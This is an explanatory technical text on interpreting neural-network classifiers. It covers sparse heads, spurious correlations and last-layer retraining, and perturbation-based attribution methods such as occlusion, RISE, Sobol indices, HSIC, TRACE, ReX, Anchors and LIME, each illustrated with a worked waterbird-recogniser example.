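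Wong and colleagues solved this problem for a series of λ values, which gives heads ranging from empty to dense, and chose the sparsest head whose validation accuracy was within 5% of the best. For ImageNet, about 20 of the 2,048 features per class were enough, and accuracy fell from 74.03% to 72.24%. Accuracy fell further, from 83.3% to 77.4%, on a task with ten kinds of scene.

They also restricted each ImageNet head to the ten features with the largest weights for each class, and then to all the other features:

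| Features available to the head | Dense head | Sparse head |
|---|---|---|
| All | 74.03% | 72.24% |
| Ten largest weights per class | 58.46% | 69.78% |
| All except those ten | 55.22% | 10.84% |

The dense head spreads the same information over many features. It loses a good deal of accuracy when it can use only its ten most heavily weighted features, but does nearly as well without them. A list of those ten is therefore a poor summary of how it classifies. The sparse head's top ten are close to both necessary and sufficient.

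People could also predict the sparse head's behaviour better than the dense head's. Wong and colleagues showed annotators pictures of five features for an unnamed class, with their weights, and asked which of three photographs the network would assign to that class with the highest probability. The annotators were right 63% of the time with the sparse head and 36% with the dense one, compared with 33% for guessing.

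Developers had retrained a language model that classifies comments as toxic or not, so that it would stop treating mentions of religions, nationalities and other identities as signs of toxicity. With a sparse head, such words were prominent in the features that counted against toxicity, which suggested that adding one could lower a toxic comment's score. Appending "christianity" to a toxic comment lowered its score from 0.52 to 0.49, below the threshold of 0.5. This result applies to the network with the sparse head. The original network has the same extractor but a different head, which may rely on different features even if its accuracy is similar.

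Later work has made heads sparser or more regular. *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation and Interpretability via Bayesian Non-negative Decision Layer* (2025) reports 75.7% accuracy on ImageNet with 0.24% of the head's weights, or about five features per class if the head has 2,048 features. At equal sparsity, its heads were generally more accurate than those of Wong and colleagues. *QPM* (2025) gives every class exactly the same small number of features, which was more accurate than fixing only the average number. *CI-CBM* (2026) applies sparse heads to networks that learn new classes in stages and use named concepts as features. The sparse head was slightly more accurate than a dense one, which the paper attributes to the dense head overfitting the artificial stand-ins that replace earlier classes during training.

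### Present and used

A property of the input is present in the feature vector if some new head could recover it, and the existing head uses it if changing it in the vector changes a score. Suppose we replace the head of the recogniser in the worked example with 3·h1 and keep the threshold of 2.5. All eight outputs stay the same. The water is still present because h2 registers it, but it is unused because no score depends on it. The original head does use the water, because the water affects its score even though it never changes the output.

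Linear probes show only that a layer contains information. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, that information may be left over from earlier processing and play no part in later layers. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that probes have recovered information from the inner layers of language models that goes beyond the models' next-word predictions. How much information a layer holds also depends on its size. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) varied the size of a recurrent network from 10 to 600 units. Accuracy on the main task hardly changed, but probes for another property did worse on the smaller networks, which suggests that large feature vectors pick up information the task doesn't require.

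Over time, a head can also stop using features correctly while they are still present, so wrong answers are weak evidence that the features are gone. In *Heads Collapse, Features Stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) trained networks on one task after another and measured forgetting in two ways. "Shallow" forgetting is the drop in the network's own accuracy on an old task, and "deep" forgetting is the drop in the accuracy of a linear probe newly fitted to the features. Mixing a few stored examples of the old tasks into later training was enough to keep the old classes linearly separable. Keeping the head accurate on those classes took far more stored examples, and the gap between the two kinds of forgetting disappeared only when nearly all the old data remained in training.

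### Birds and backgrounds

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, looked for the same gap in networks that rely on the wrong cue. They used Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto photographs of places, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the standard training set of 4,795 images, about 95% of the birds have the matching background, water for waterbirds and land for landbirds, and only 240 images break the pattern. The bird is the core feature, and the background is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but isn't what makes the label correct.

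Kirichenko and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further on versions of this collection with different proportions of matching backgrounds. They tested each network on ordinary images and on the same birds against plain grey. The table gives worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among the combinations of bird and background (or between the two types of bird, for the grey images).

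| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% matching backgrounds | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% matching | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% matching | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained on images with 100% matching backgrounds misclassified most images in its worst group, but when the background was removed, it recognised the birds about as well as any of the other networks. It had therefore learned features for the bird, but the background features outweighed them when both were present.

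The network in the last row, trained only on grey backgrounds, could not have learned that water goes with waterbirds, yet it reached just 75.2% on ordinary images. Unfamiliar backgrounds can evidently lower a network's accuracy even without a learned correlation. The fall from 91.9% to 73.8% to 38.4% as the correlation in training rises is better evidence that the network relies on the background. The problem isn't specific to backgrounds, because reversing the task had a similar effect. When the network had to classify the background and all training images matched, its worst-group accuracy was 36.1% on ordinary images and 92.7% with the bird removed.

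The logits suggest how this happens. Kirichenko and colleagues ran a trained network on each full test image, on the bird alone and on the background alone. The logit for the full image was close to the sum of the other two. The worked recogniser behaves the same way, with 3 for the bird alone, 2 for the water alone and 5 for both. (The beak and the feet don't add up like this, since each scores 0 alone and together they score 3.)

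Suppose a network labels an image "waterbird" when its score is positive. A waterbird adds 2 to the score, a water background adds 3, and a land background subtracts 3. A waterbird on land then scores −1, so the network misclassifies it. If a grey background adds nothing, the same bird scores 2 there and the network classifies it correctly. Additive scores are consistent with an extractor that has separate features for bird and background, but they don't prove that it does, because other features can produce the same scores.

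### Retraining only the last layer

If the bird is present in the features but the head gives it too little weight, a new head should fix the problem. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with a method they call deep feature reweighting. They froze the extractor, discarded the head and fitted a new one by logistic regression on a small set with the same number of images from each group. They used an absolute-value penalty, like the one in the elastic net, and averaged the weights from ten random balanced subsets.

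| Task | Spurious feature | Worst group, before and after | Mean, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| Blond or not (CelebA) | gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| Relation between two sentences (MultiNLI) | negation words | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| Toxic comment or not (CivilComments) | mentions of identity groups | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

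The mean falls because it weights the groups by their share of the training data, where the spurious feature helps. On Waterbirds, the new head's worst-group accuracy was slightly better than the 91.4% of Group DRO, a leading method that trains the whole network and needs group labels for every training image. The small balanced set could not have produced this result without the existing extractor. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained all the layers from scratch on that set, worst-group accuracy was only 35.6%.

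Earlier work had found that a new head helps even when the retraining data is as unbalanced as the training set, which made the reason for the gains less clear. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) first suspected neural collapse, which might tie the original head to class means that the large groups dominate. Their experiments did not support this, and collapse did not appear within the usual training time on four datasets. Retraining improved on the original network only when the groups were better balanced in the new data than in the training set. The advantage therefore comes mainly from data in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label.

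Retraining the head has a limited effect. On images with conflicting shape and texture, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 classified by shape 21.4% of the time. After Kirichenko and colleagues retrained its head on pictures with altered textures, this rose to 34.0%. A network trained only on such pictures reached 81.4%.

### When the useful features are mixed or missing

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, repeated the method on medical images, classifying skin lesions as malignant or benign. Nearly half of the benign training images show a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin, and none of the malignant ones do.

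| Group | Original head | Retrained head |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.29% | 77.72% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.77% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.38% | 85.84% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.00% | 98.61% |
| Average | 90.12% | 87.43% |

Accuracy on the worst group rose by 21 points, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell by almost 17. The new head was much more accurate on both classes when a patch was present, whereas a head that had stopped using the patch should be about equally accurate with and without one. Le and colleagues had to paste patches into malignant images to create the missing group, so one possible reason is that the new head learned to tell pasted patches from real ones.

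In the new head, 96% of the weights were zero on the skin images and 65% on Waterbirds. Le and colleagues interpret this as training having removed irrelevant features. But the penalty would produce many zeros anyway, especially with at most 240 images for fitting 2,048 weights. It can also drop a useful feature that largely duplicates another.

Activation maps of single features showed three patterns. Some features responded to the patch or the edge of the image, and the new head had dropped these. Others responded only to the lesion. A third group responded to the lesion when there was no patch but to the patch when there was one, and the new head had kept some of these. These are selected examples, and Le and colleagues acknowledge that the maps may be inaccurate.

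Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, measured such mixing by intervention. Their images have a photograph of an object in one half, which determines the label, and a handwritten digit in the other, which correlates with it. They replaced one half at a time with that of another image, recorded how much the output changed, and computed the core feature's share of the total:

core share = E_core / (E_core + E_spurious).

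If we hide regions instead of replacing them, the bird in the worked example has an effect of 3 and the water has an effect of 2, so the core share is 3/5, or 60%. In Chew and Wang's network, the share was 69.9% after ordinary training and 81.6% after they retrained the head. It was 95.6% in a network trained without the correlation.

They trace the shortfall to averaging each feature map before the head. The same map responded to the object in one place and to the digit in another, so its average mixed the two responses. When they replaced the plain average with a trained one that weights positions differently for each image, the share rose to 95.2%.

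A linear head can sometimes separate two cues even when the features mix them. If g1 = h1 + h2 and g2 = h1 − h2, the head can compute 1.5·g1 + 1.5·g2 = 3·h1, which removes the water cue, h2. The head fails if no combination of the features cancels the spurious cue and keeps the core one, or if there are too few images to find that combination. Chew and Wang also added another dense layer before the head, which raised the share only to 83.0%.

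Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, found much cleaner separation. They trained small networks on strings of +1s and −1s in which one group of entries determined the label and a second group usually predicted it through a simpler rule. Almost every hidden unit specialised in one group or the other. The units for the simpler rule remained even after the network had fully learned the correct one, and retraining the head mainly reduced the weights it gave them. These inputs keep the two cues in separate entries, whereas averaging over an image merges cues from different places. This may explain much of the difference from the skin lesion results.

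The extractor may also learn the core feature too weakly. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, analysed a two-layer linear network in which both features predict the label with some noise. With noise variances η²_core and η²_spurious, the training loss is lowest when the core feature receives the fraction

α = η²_spurious / (η²_core + η²_spurious)

of the weight. If the variances are 1 for the core feature and 4 for the spurious one, α is 0.8. If they are the other way round, it is 0.2. A new head would then have to multiply the core part by five to restore it to full size, and where the features mix the two, it would also multiply the spurious noise by five. Ye and colleagues conclude that retraining the head works well only if the core feature is the less noisy of the two. Waterbirds meets this condition, since the bird always matches the label and the background matches it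 95% of the time. In experiments that violated the condition, training made the features worse for a new head than they had been after pretraining.

Pretraining also matters for the original result. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds from random weights, retraining the head raised worst-group accuracy from 6.9% to only 53.9%. With an extractor trained on ImageNet alone, a new head reached 88.7%. Much of the information about the birds was therefore probably in the network before it was trained on the misleading backgrounds. On the much larger CelebA dataset, however, a new head reached 85.0% even with an extractor trained from random weights.

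A new head can succeed at a task the extractor was never trained for. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network only to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, then fitted a new head to identify the second digit in images that also contained a 7 or a 9. The new head was 92.5% accurate. With cars and trucks in place of the 7s and 9s, accuracy was 61.4%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

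## How can relevance be measured by hiding parts of the input?

A learned feature's contribution to a logit is its value times a weight. An explainer that has access only to inputs and outputs can't read either number, but it can hide parts of the input and compare the outputs. Ivanovs, Kadikis and Ozols (2021), in *Perturbation-based methods for explaining deep neural networks*, point out that this lets people test one guess after another on the same network. The main obstacle is that d parts, each visible or hidden, give 2^d versions of the input, so practical methods try only some of them.

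### The choices behind every method

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 existing methods by three choices: what replaces the hidden parts, which output to watch, and how to summarise its changes. Before making these choices, one has to decide how to divide the input into parts.

Let S be the set of visible parts and u(S) the watched output when everything else is hidden. For the recogniser in the worked example, the table of eight scores gives u(S) for every S. For example, u({A, B, C}) = 5, u({A, B}) = 3 and u({C}) = 2. For a real image, the table is too large to fill in, so a method's relevance values summarise the few rows it has tried.

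The parts of an image can be single pixels, squares or superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels). In a text they can be words, and in a spectrogram, stretches of time or bands of frequency. Smaller parts give a finer relevance map but far more combinations of parts to hide.

The fill for a hidden region can be black, grey, a blurred copy of the image or content from a generative model, and the choice can change the result considerably. In the worked recogniser, hiding a region sets it to 0.

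Relevance depends on which output we measure, even when the recogniser and the fill stay the same. Suppose we turn the recogniser's score in the worked example into a probability by applying softmax to it and a fixed score of 2.5 for "other". The full photograph then has a probability of 0.92 for "waterbird". Hiding the beak lowers it by 0.55 and hiding the water lowers it by 0.30, so the beak is 1.8 times as relevant as the water. If we use the score instead, the drops are 3 and 2, so the beak is only 1.5 times as relevant.

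Some methods measure how hiding a part of the input changes the loss, which depends on the true label. If an image classifier mistakes a pheasant for a waterbird because it is beside a lake, the lake has positive relevance for the "waterbird" score. But its relevance is negative when measured by how much it reduces the loss, because it makes the prediction worse.

With access to the network's internals, one can also measure how hiding parts of the input changes a learned feature. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) search for a small part of the image that preserves a chosen output. Their search needs gradients, so it does not work on a strict black box. For the same image, they got different maps depending on whether they preserved the class probability, the network's summary vector for the whole image or its separate vectors for image patches. The worked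 recogniser also gives different results depending on what is preserved, since the beak and feet are enough for the label, but the feature vector (1, 1) takes all three regions.

### Occlusion

Occlusion hides one part at a time. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used it to check whether an ImageNet network recognised the object itself or only its surroundings. The procedure is short:

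1. Run the network on the full image and note the probability of the class.
2. Cover one corner with a grey square and run the network again.
3. Record the new probability at the position of the square.
4. Move the square by a fixed step and repeat until it has covered the whole image.

The recorded changes form a heat map of the image (*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2016). The number of runs depends on the size of the square and the step. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) ran occlusion on 224×224 images with a 64×64 square and a step of 8 pixels. If the square stays inside the image, it has 21 positions in each direction, which makes 441 runs.

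One of Zeiler and Fergus's three examples shows a Pomeranian with a tennis ball. The probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face. They also recorded the most probable label for each position of the square, and it changed to "tennis ball" when the square hid the face but not the ball. For most other positions the label stayed the same, so the map of labels had much less detail than the map of probabilities.

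They also tracked the strongest feature map in the last convolutional layer. In a photograph of a car, this map responded to the text on the car, but the class probability was most sensitive to the wheel. The head combines many feature maps, so the region that activates the strongest one may not be the one that matters most to the class.

If D is the set of all parts, occlusion assigns part i the value

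a_i = u(D) − u(D without i).

For the recogniser in the worked example, occlusion gives the beak a relevance of 5 − 2 = 3, the feet 5 − 2 = 3 and the water 5 − 3 = 2. These values add up to 8, more than the score of 5, because occlusion counts the first learned feature's contribution of 3 twice. That feature needs both the beak and the feet, so hiding either one removes its whole contribution.

Occlusion can also miss a contribution entirely. Suppose a photograph shows two waterbirds and h1 stays at 1 as long as at least one is visible. Hiding either bird alone doesn't change the score, so each gets a value of 0, even though hiding both lowers the score by 3. A square big enough to cover both birds would reveal the effect, but nobody knows in advance which parts can substitute for each other.

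### RISE

Petsiuk and colleagues hide many parts at once and at random. Their method, RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation), gives each pixel the average score of the images in which that pixel is visible. If a pixel matters, images that include it should score higher on average. With image I, masks M_1 to M_N and f for the score, the value of pixel λ is

S(λ) = 1/(E[M]·N) · Σ_i f(I ⊙ M_i) · M_i(λ).

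The symbol ⊙ means multiplying each pixel by its entry in the mask, where 1 leaves the pixel unchanged and 0 makes it black. E[M] is the average mask value, which is 0.5 if pixels are visible half the time. The formula weights each mask by the score it produced and adds up the weighted masks.

Switching every pixel on or off independently would cause two problems. Such masks produce speckled images, on which small pixel changes can alter the score a lot, and a 224×224 image has 2^50,176 of them. Petsiuk and colleagues instead build each mask from a coarse grid:

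1. Draw a 7×7 grid and set each cell to 1 with probability 0.5 and to 0 otherwise.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256×256 pixels with bilinear interpolation, which makes the edges between cells gradual.
3. Cut out a 224×224 window at a random position, so that the cell borders fall in different places each time.

This leaves 2^49 grids, about 560 trillion, of which they sampled 4,000 for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. After enlargement, mask values range from 0 to 1, so many pixels are dimmed rather than hidden.

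The maps can help explain errors. In a photograph of several sheep, ResNet-50 also gave some probability to "cow", and the RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data may have contained few black sheep, but the map alone cannot confirm this. They acknowledge that RISE needs a lot of computation and that its maps can be noisy, especially when objects differ in size.

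### Why RISE and occlusion disagree

With three regions, we can use each of the eight masks once instead of sampling. The beak is visible in four of them, with scores of 5, 3, 2 and 0, so its RISE value is 10/4 = 2.5. The feet also get 2.5. The water is visible in masks with scores of 5, 2, 2 and 2, so its value is 11/4 = 2.75, which ranks it first, whereas occlusion ranked it last.

The beak matters only when the feet are visible. Occlusion leaves the feet visible when it hides the beak, but the RISE masks show the feet only half the time. Across those masks, the beak adds 3 in half the cases and nothing in the rest, or 1.5 on average. The water adds 2 regardless of which other parts are visible.

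A part's RISE value is the overall mean score plus a share of its average effect:

S_i = mean + (1 − p) · (average effect of i),

where p is the probability that a part is visible. With p = 0.5, the mean is 1.75. The beak gets 1.75 + 0.5·1.5 = 2.5 and the water 1.75 + 0.5·2 = 2.75. A fourth region with no effect at all would get 1.75, so a RISE value means something only in comparison with the others in the same map.

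The order also depends on p. The beak's average effect is 3p, which exceeds the water's 2 when p is above 2/3. If each region is visible 80% of the time, the beak gets 4.0 and the water 3.92, so RISE ranks the beak first, as occlusion does. Setting p to the usual 0.5 is therefore a substantive choice about how much weight each masked version of the image gets.

Covert and colleagues connect these methods to cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a joint payoff among players. Occlusion measures a part's effect only when all other parts are present. RISE is close to the Banzhaf value, which is the mean score with the part visible minus the mean score with it hidden, when every combination of parts is equally likely. The Banzhaf values here are 1.5 for the beak, 1.5 for the feet and 2 for the water. Shapley values, the most common summary among the 26 methods, instead average a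 part's effect over all orders in which parts can be added.

The Banzhaf value is also more consistent when someone divides the input into different parts. If we merge beak and feet into one region, "bird", its Banzhaf value is 3, the sum of the two old values. Occlusion also gives the merged region 3, but it gave the separate regions 3 each. A user would think that the bird counts three times as much as the water (6 against 2) if the occlusion map shows beak and feet separately, but one and a half times as much (3 against 2) if it shows them merged.

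Disagreement of this kind is common on real data. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that every method makes assumptions and that studies should report them along with the heat map. Neither order in the worked example is a mistake, because occlusion measures how much this photograph's score depends on each region, while RISE shows which regions tend to go with high scores when much of the photograph is missing.

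Sampling adds another source of disagreement. If we draw N random masks for the worked recogniser, the standard error of the difference between water and beak is about 2.9/√N. With 100 masks, that is 0.29, more than the true difference of 0.25, so the order would often be wrong. With 4,000 masks, it is about 0.05. The example has only three regions, but it shows why RISE needs thousands of runs to rank regions with similar values.

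### Measuring variance and dependence

Instead of averaging the scores, one can ask how much of their variation each region accounts for. Sobol indices, a standard tool of sensitivity analysis, do this by splitting the variance of the output. If m_i says whether region i is visible, its first-order index is

S_i = Var(E[u | m_i]) / Var(u),

the share of the variance that region i explains alone. The total index adds everything that region i does in combination with others:

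T_i = E[Var(u | all the other regions)] / Var(u).

In the worked recogniser, with each region visible half the time, the scores have a variance of 2.69. The water contributes 1.00, the beak and feet contribute 0.56 each on their own, and the interaction between beak and feet contributes another 0.56. The beak's first-order index is 0.56/2.69 = 0.21 and its total index is 1.125/2.69 = 0.42, while the water's index is 0.37 in both versions. The first-order indices rank the water first, as RISE does, and the total indices rank it last, as occlusion does. The rankings differ because only the total indices credit the beak and the feet with the effect they have together.

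To estimate a total index, one draws a mask, redraws the state of region i, and averages the squared difference between the two scores over many masks. Half of this average, divided by the variance, is T_i. With N starting masks and d regions, this takes N·(d + 1) runs. For a 7×7 grid and 32 starting masks, that is 1,600 runs, compared with the 8,000 that Petsiuk and colleagues used for RISE on ResNet-50. The count is lower because N is small, and keeping N small is easier with sequences of masks that cover the possible combinations more evenly than random draws. Even so, 32 masks may not be enough for a given image.

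Methods based on dependence avoid the factor of d + 1. They use the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of statistical dependence, which Novello and colleagues applied to image regions in 2022. For N masks, one makes two N×N tables. The first records whether region i is in the same state in each pair of masks. The second records how similar the pair's scores s and s′ are, for example as

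exp(−(s − s′)²/(2σ²)).

To compute HSIC, we centre both tables so that every row and column averages zero, then average the products of matching entries. HSIC is large if masks that agree on region i also tend to have similar scores. Only the first table changes from region to region, so the same N runs can be used for every region. With σ = 2, the recogniser in the worked example has HSIC values of 0.026 for the beak, 0.026 for the feet and 0.048 for the water, the same order as under RISE.

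HSIC compares whole distributions of scores, whereas RISE compares only means. Suppose the score is always 2 when a region is hidden, and 1 or 3 equally often when it is visible. The region's average effect is 0, so RISE treats it as irrelevant, but its total Sobol index and HSIC are positive. However, neither of these measures shows whether a region raises or lowers the score. A region that lowers the score by 2 gets the same Sobol index as one that raises it by 2, so a bright spot on the map may be evidence against the class.

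HSIC can miss a region that affects the score only through its interaction with another region. If the score is 1 when exactly one of two regions is visible and 0 otherwise, knowing the state of one region doesn't change the distribution of the score. HSIC is therefore 0 for both regions, while the total Sobol index is 1 for both.

### Searching with fewer queries

Many recent methods search for the most informative combination of regions instead of sampling at random. The simplest is a greedy search, which starts from a fully hidden image and repeatedly reveals the region that raises the score most, until it has ranked them all. The number of runs grows with the square of the number of regions. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports about 4,100 runs per image with 64 regions. PhaseWin, an earlier method by the same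 group, needed about 1,500 to 2,200, and its number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of regions.

Greedy search can also miss the best pair of regions, because it never hides a region again after revealing it. In the worked recogniser, the beak and feet each score 0 alone and the water scores 2, so the search reveals the water first. Adding either of the other regions leaves the score at 2, but the beak and feet together score 3. Since the best single region isn't part of the best pair, no ranking of the three regions can put both at the top.

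Gu and colleagues' main method, TRACE, therefore searches directly for the best set of a fixed size k:

1. Draw many masks with exactly k visible regions, at first giving every region the same chance.
2. Run the model on each masked image and keep the masks with the highest scores.
3. Raise the chances of regions that occur often in these masks and lower the chances of the others.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds and return the best mask found.

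With k = 2, the recogniser in the worked example has only three possible masks, so TRACE would soon find the beak and feet. The number of runs is the number of rounds times the number of masks per round, regardless of how many regions the image has. The resulting set may not be the best possible one and can differ between searches, and the user has to choose k in advance.

If the user wants a complete ranking, TRACE can rank the first regions and greedy search can rank the rest. On a ResNet-101, this took about 9 to 11% fewer runs than greedy search alone. The main quality measures, which track how far the score recovers as the ranked regions reappear, improved by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the saving in runs therefore comes from skipping the complete ranking, which many users don't need.

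Another way to reduce queries is to train a second network to produce the explanations. Covert and colleagues mention CXPlain, which computes occlusion-style values for many examples and trains a network to predict them. Explaining a new image then takes a single run of that network. This shifts computation to the training stage, and the resulting values predict the effect of hiding each part rather than measure it.

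### Models that answer in text

The same methods work on models that take an image and produce text, as long as one can define a score. In 2018, Petsiuk and colleagues applied RISE to a captioning model, which generates a sentence one word at a time. Their score was the probability of a given word, given the image and the words before it. For the caption "A horse and carriage on a city street", they made separate maps for "horse" and "carriage". Words outside the model's own caption can be scored too, and they also made a map for "white".

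Gu and colleagues use the probability of an answer's first token under a fixed question. They tested TRACE on POPE and RePOPE, two sets of questions about whether an object is present in an image, with the open models Qwen2.5-VL-3B and LLaVA-v1.5-7B. These models sometimes say "yes" about objects that are not there. In one experiment, Gu and colleagues looked for a mask that would make the model correct a wrong answer:

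| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | LLaVA-v1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CAM | 188 of 270 (69.6%) | 205 of 300 (68.3%) |
| IGOS++ | 196 of 270 (72.6%) | 211 of 300 (70.3%) |
| TRACE, one mask | 255 of 270 (94.4%) | 288 of 300 (96.0%) |

The two comparison methods use the model's internals and could try a series of masks, while TRACE was allowed only one. TRACE took about 16 seconds per image on the first model and 22 on the second. These results come from TRACE's developers, and the comparison leaves out greedy search, which did nearly as well as TRACE in their other tests.

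The success rates are also weaker evidence of what caused the original answers than they seem. The search tries many masks and keeps the one that scores best for the target answer, and a yes-or-no question has only one other answer to switch to. A mask can therefore produce the right answer even if the regions it hides didn't cause the wrong one. The probability of the first token is also a poor summary of longer answers, because the decisive word may come late.

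### When only the label is visible

All the methods so far can run on a recogniser that returns only a label, by treating the label as a score of 1 if it stays the same and 0 if it changes. For the worked recogniser, the three kinds of output give these values:

| Output watched | Occlusion: beak, feet, water | RISE: beak, feet, water |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 3, 3, 2 | 2.5, 2.5, 2.75 |
| Probability | 0.55, 0.55, 0.30 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.51 |
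| Label | 1, 1, 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.25 |

With labels, RISE ranks the water last. The water's value of 0.25 is the share of all eight masks that get the label "waterbird", because the water never changes the label. Switching the output to labels reversed the RISE order, even though the recogniser, masks and fill stayed the same.

For labels, it is more natural to ask which parts are enough to keep the decision. A set of parts is sufficient if the label stays the same when everything else is hidden. A sufficient set is minimal if no smaller set inside it is also sufficient. The full photograph has two sufficient sets, {A, B, C} and {A, B}. Only {A, B} is minimal, because the beak and feet are enough for "waterbird" without the water, and no single region is enough alone.

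An image can have several minimal sufficient sets, sometimes of different sizes. If the recogniser's threshold in the worked example were 1.5 instead of 2.5, the water alone would be sufficient, and so would the beak and feet together. Both sets would be minimal, even though one is larger. If an explainer reported only the water, readers could wrongly conclude that the recogniser ignores the bird.

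Finding a minimal set can take few runs of the network. One starts with the full image, hides one part, and leaves it hidden if the label stays the same. After doing this once for each part, the parts still visible form a sufficient set. In the worked example, hiding the water first leads to {A, B} after three runs. Covert and colleagues describe a similar 2014 method for images, which removes groups of pixels as long as the probability of the correct class doesn't fall.

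The result is guaranteed to be minimal only if revealing more parts never changes the label back. If some parts count against the class, a smaller set may be sufficient even though removing any single part changes the label. Checking every smaller set would again take an exponential number of runs.

### ReX and Anchors

In ReX, a tool for black-box image recognisers, an explanation is a minimal sufficient set of pixels. Under the definition in *Activation-Deactivation* (Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler, 2025), the recogniser must return the original label when these pixels are visible and the rest are replaced by a masking value, and no strict subset of these pixels may have the same effect.

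The tool takes its approach from the theory of actual causality, which studies what caused a particular event. In that theory, responsibility measures how close a part is to being decisive. If at least k other things must change before changing this part alters the outcome, its degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1). The beak and feet have k = 0 and a responsibility of 1 for the label "waterbird". In the photograph with two birds and no water, hiding one bird changes the label only if the other is already hidden, so each has k = 1 and a responsibility of 1/2, whereas occlusion gave both birds 0.

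ReX approximates a variant of this measure called sufficient responsibility. It first maps responsibility over the image, then uses the map to guide the extraction of one or more minimal sufficient sets. The second stage doesn't depend on how the map was made, so Chanchal and colleagues could also run it on maps from other explainers, including LIME, which fits a simple model to the recogniser's outputs on altered inputs.

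A label can stay the same while the recogniser becomes much less certain. Where probabilities are available, Chanchal and colleagues therefore also require a set to keep a given fraction of the original confidence, up to 90%. In the worked example, the recogniser gives the label a probability of 0.92 for the full photograph and 0.62 for the beak and feet alone, {A, B}. That set is enough if half the original confidence must be kept. If the requirement is 70%, or about 0.64, only the full photograph is sufficient. The stricter requirement makes the water part of the explanation, although the recogniser is the same.

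A sufficient set also may not make sense to a person. Chanchal and colleagues show sets for which EfficientNet-V2 returned "ibex" or "platypus" although no part of the animal was visible. The set they found also depended on the fill used for the hidden parts.

Anchors, a method Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2018, uses a less strict test. An anchor is a set of parts that, when held fixed, keeps the label the same with high probability, for example 95%, while the other parts vary at random. This probability is the anchor's precision. The anchor's coverage is the share of all varied inputs that contain it. The method searches for the anchor with the highest coverage among those that are precise enough. It extends promising sets one part at a time and queries the model mostly about candidates whose precision is still uncertain.

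With each region of the worked recogniser visible half the time, the possible anchors compare as follows:

| Visible for certain | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 25% | 100% |
| beak | 50% | 50% |
| water | 25% | 50% |
| beak and water | 50% | 25% |
| beak and feet | 100% | 25% |
| all three | 100% | 12.5% |

The beak and feet form the anchor because adding the water halves the coverage without improving the precision. In this example, the anchor is the same as the minimal sufficient set.

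The two kinds of explanation can differ when a part counts against the class. Suppose the photograph also shows a branch that lowers the score by 1. The full photograph then scores 4, and beak and feet alone still score 3, so they are sufficient with everything else hidden. But if the branch is visible and the water is hidden, the score drops to 2 and the label changes. This happens in a quarter of the random cases, so beak and feet have a precision of only 75%. To reach 95%, an anchor with beak and feet must also include the water, which keeps the score at 4 or higher whether or not the branch is visible.

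The claim that the water never changes the label also depends on each region being either fully shown or fully hidden. Suppose a mask dims the beak to 0.8, as the smooth masks in RISE can. Then h1 = 0.8 and the bird contributes 2.4. With the water, the score is 4.4 and the label is "waterbird". Without it, the score is 2.4 and the label is "other". An explainer that uses only labels and switches regions fully on or off would give the water no relevance, even though removing the water changes the label when the beak is slightly dimmed.

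## How do surrogate models and Shapley values divide a score among input features?

The occlusion values for the worked recogniser add up to 8, but its score is 5. The RISE values all include the overall mean, so neither set divides the 5 points among the regions. One way to divide them is to fit a surrogate, a simple model that approximates the recogniser's score by adding up one number for each visible region. Another is to use rules from cooperative game theory. The two approaches are closely related.

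### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which fits a surrogate around a single input. For an image, the procedure is as follows:

1. Divide the image into superpixels.
2. Draw a random mask by choosing how many superpixels stay visible and then which ones. Paint the others grey.
3. Run the recogniser on the masked image and record the probability of the class.
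4. Give the mask a weight that falls with its distance D from the full image, π = exp(−D²/σ²).
5. Repeat this many times, then fit a linear model to the recorded probabilities, using at most K superpixels.

The linear model is g(z) = w_0 + Σ w_i·z_i, where z_i is 1 if superpixel i is visible and 0 if it is hidden. LIME looks for the weights that minimise

Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))².

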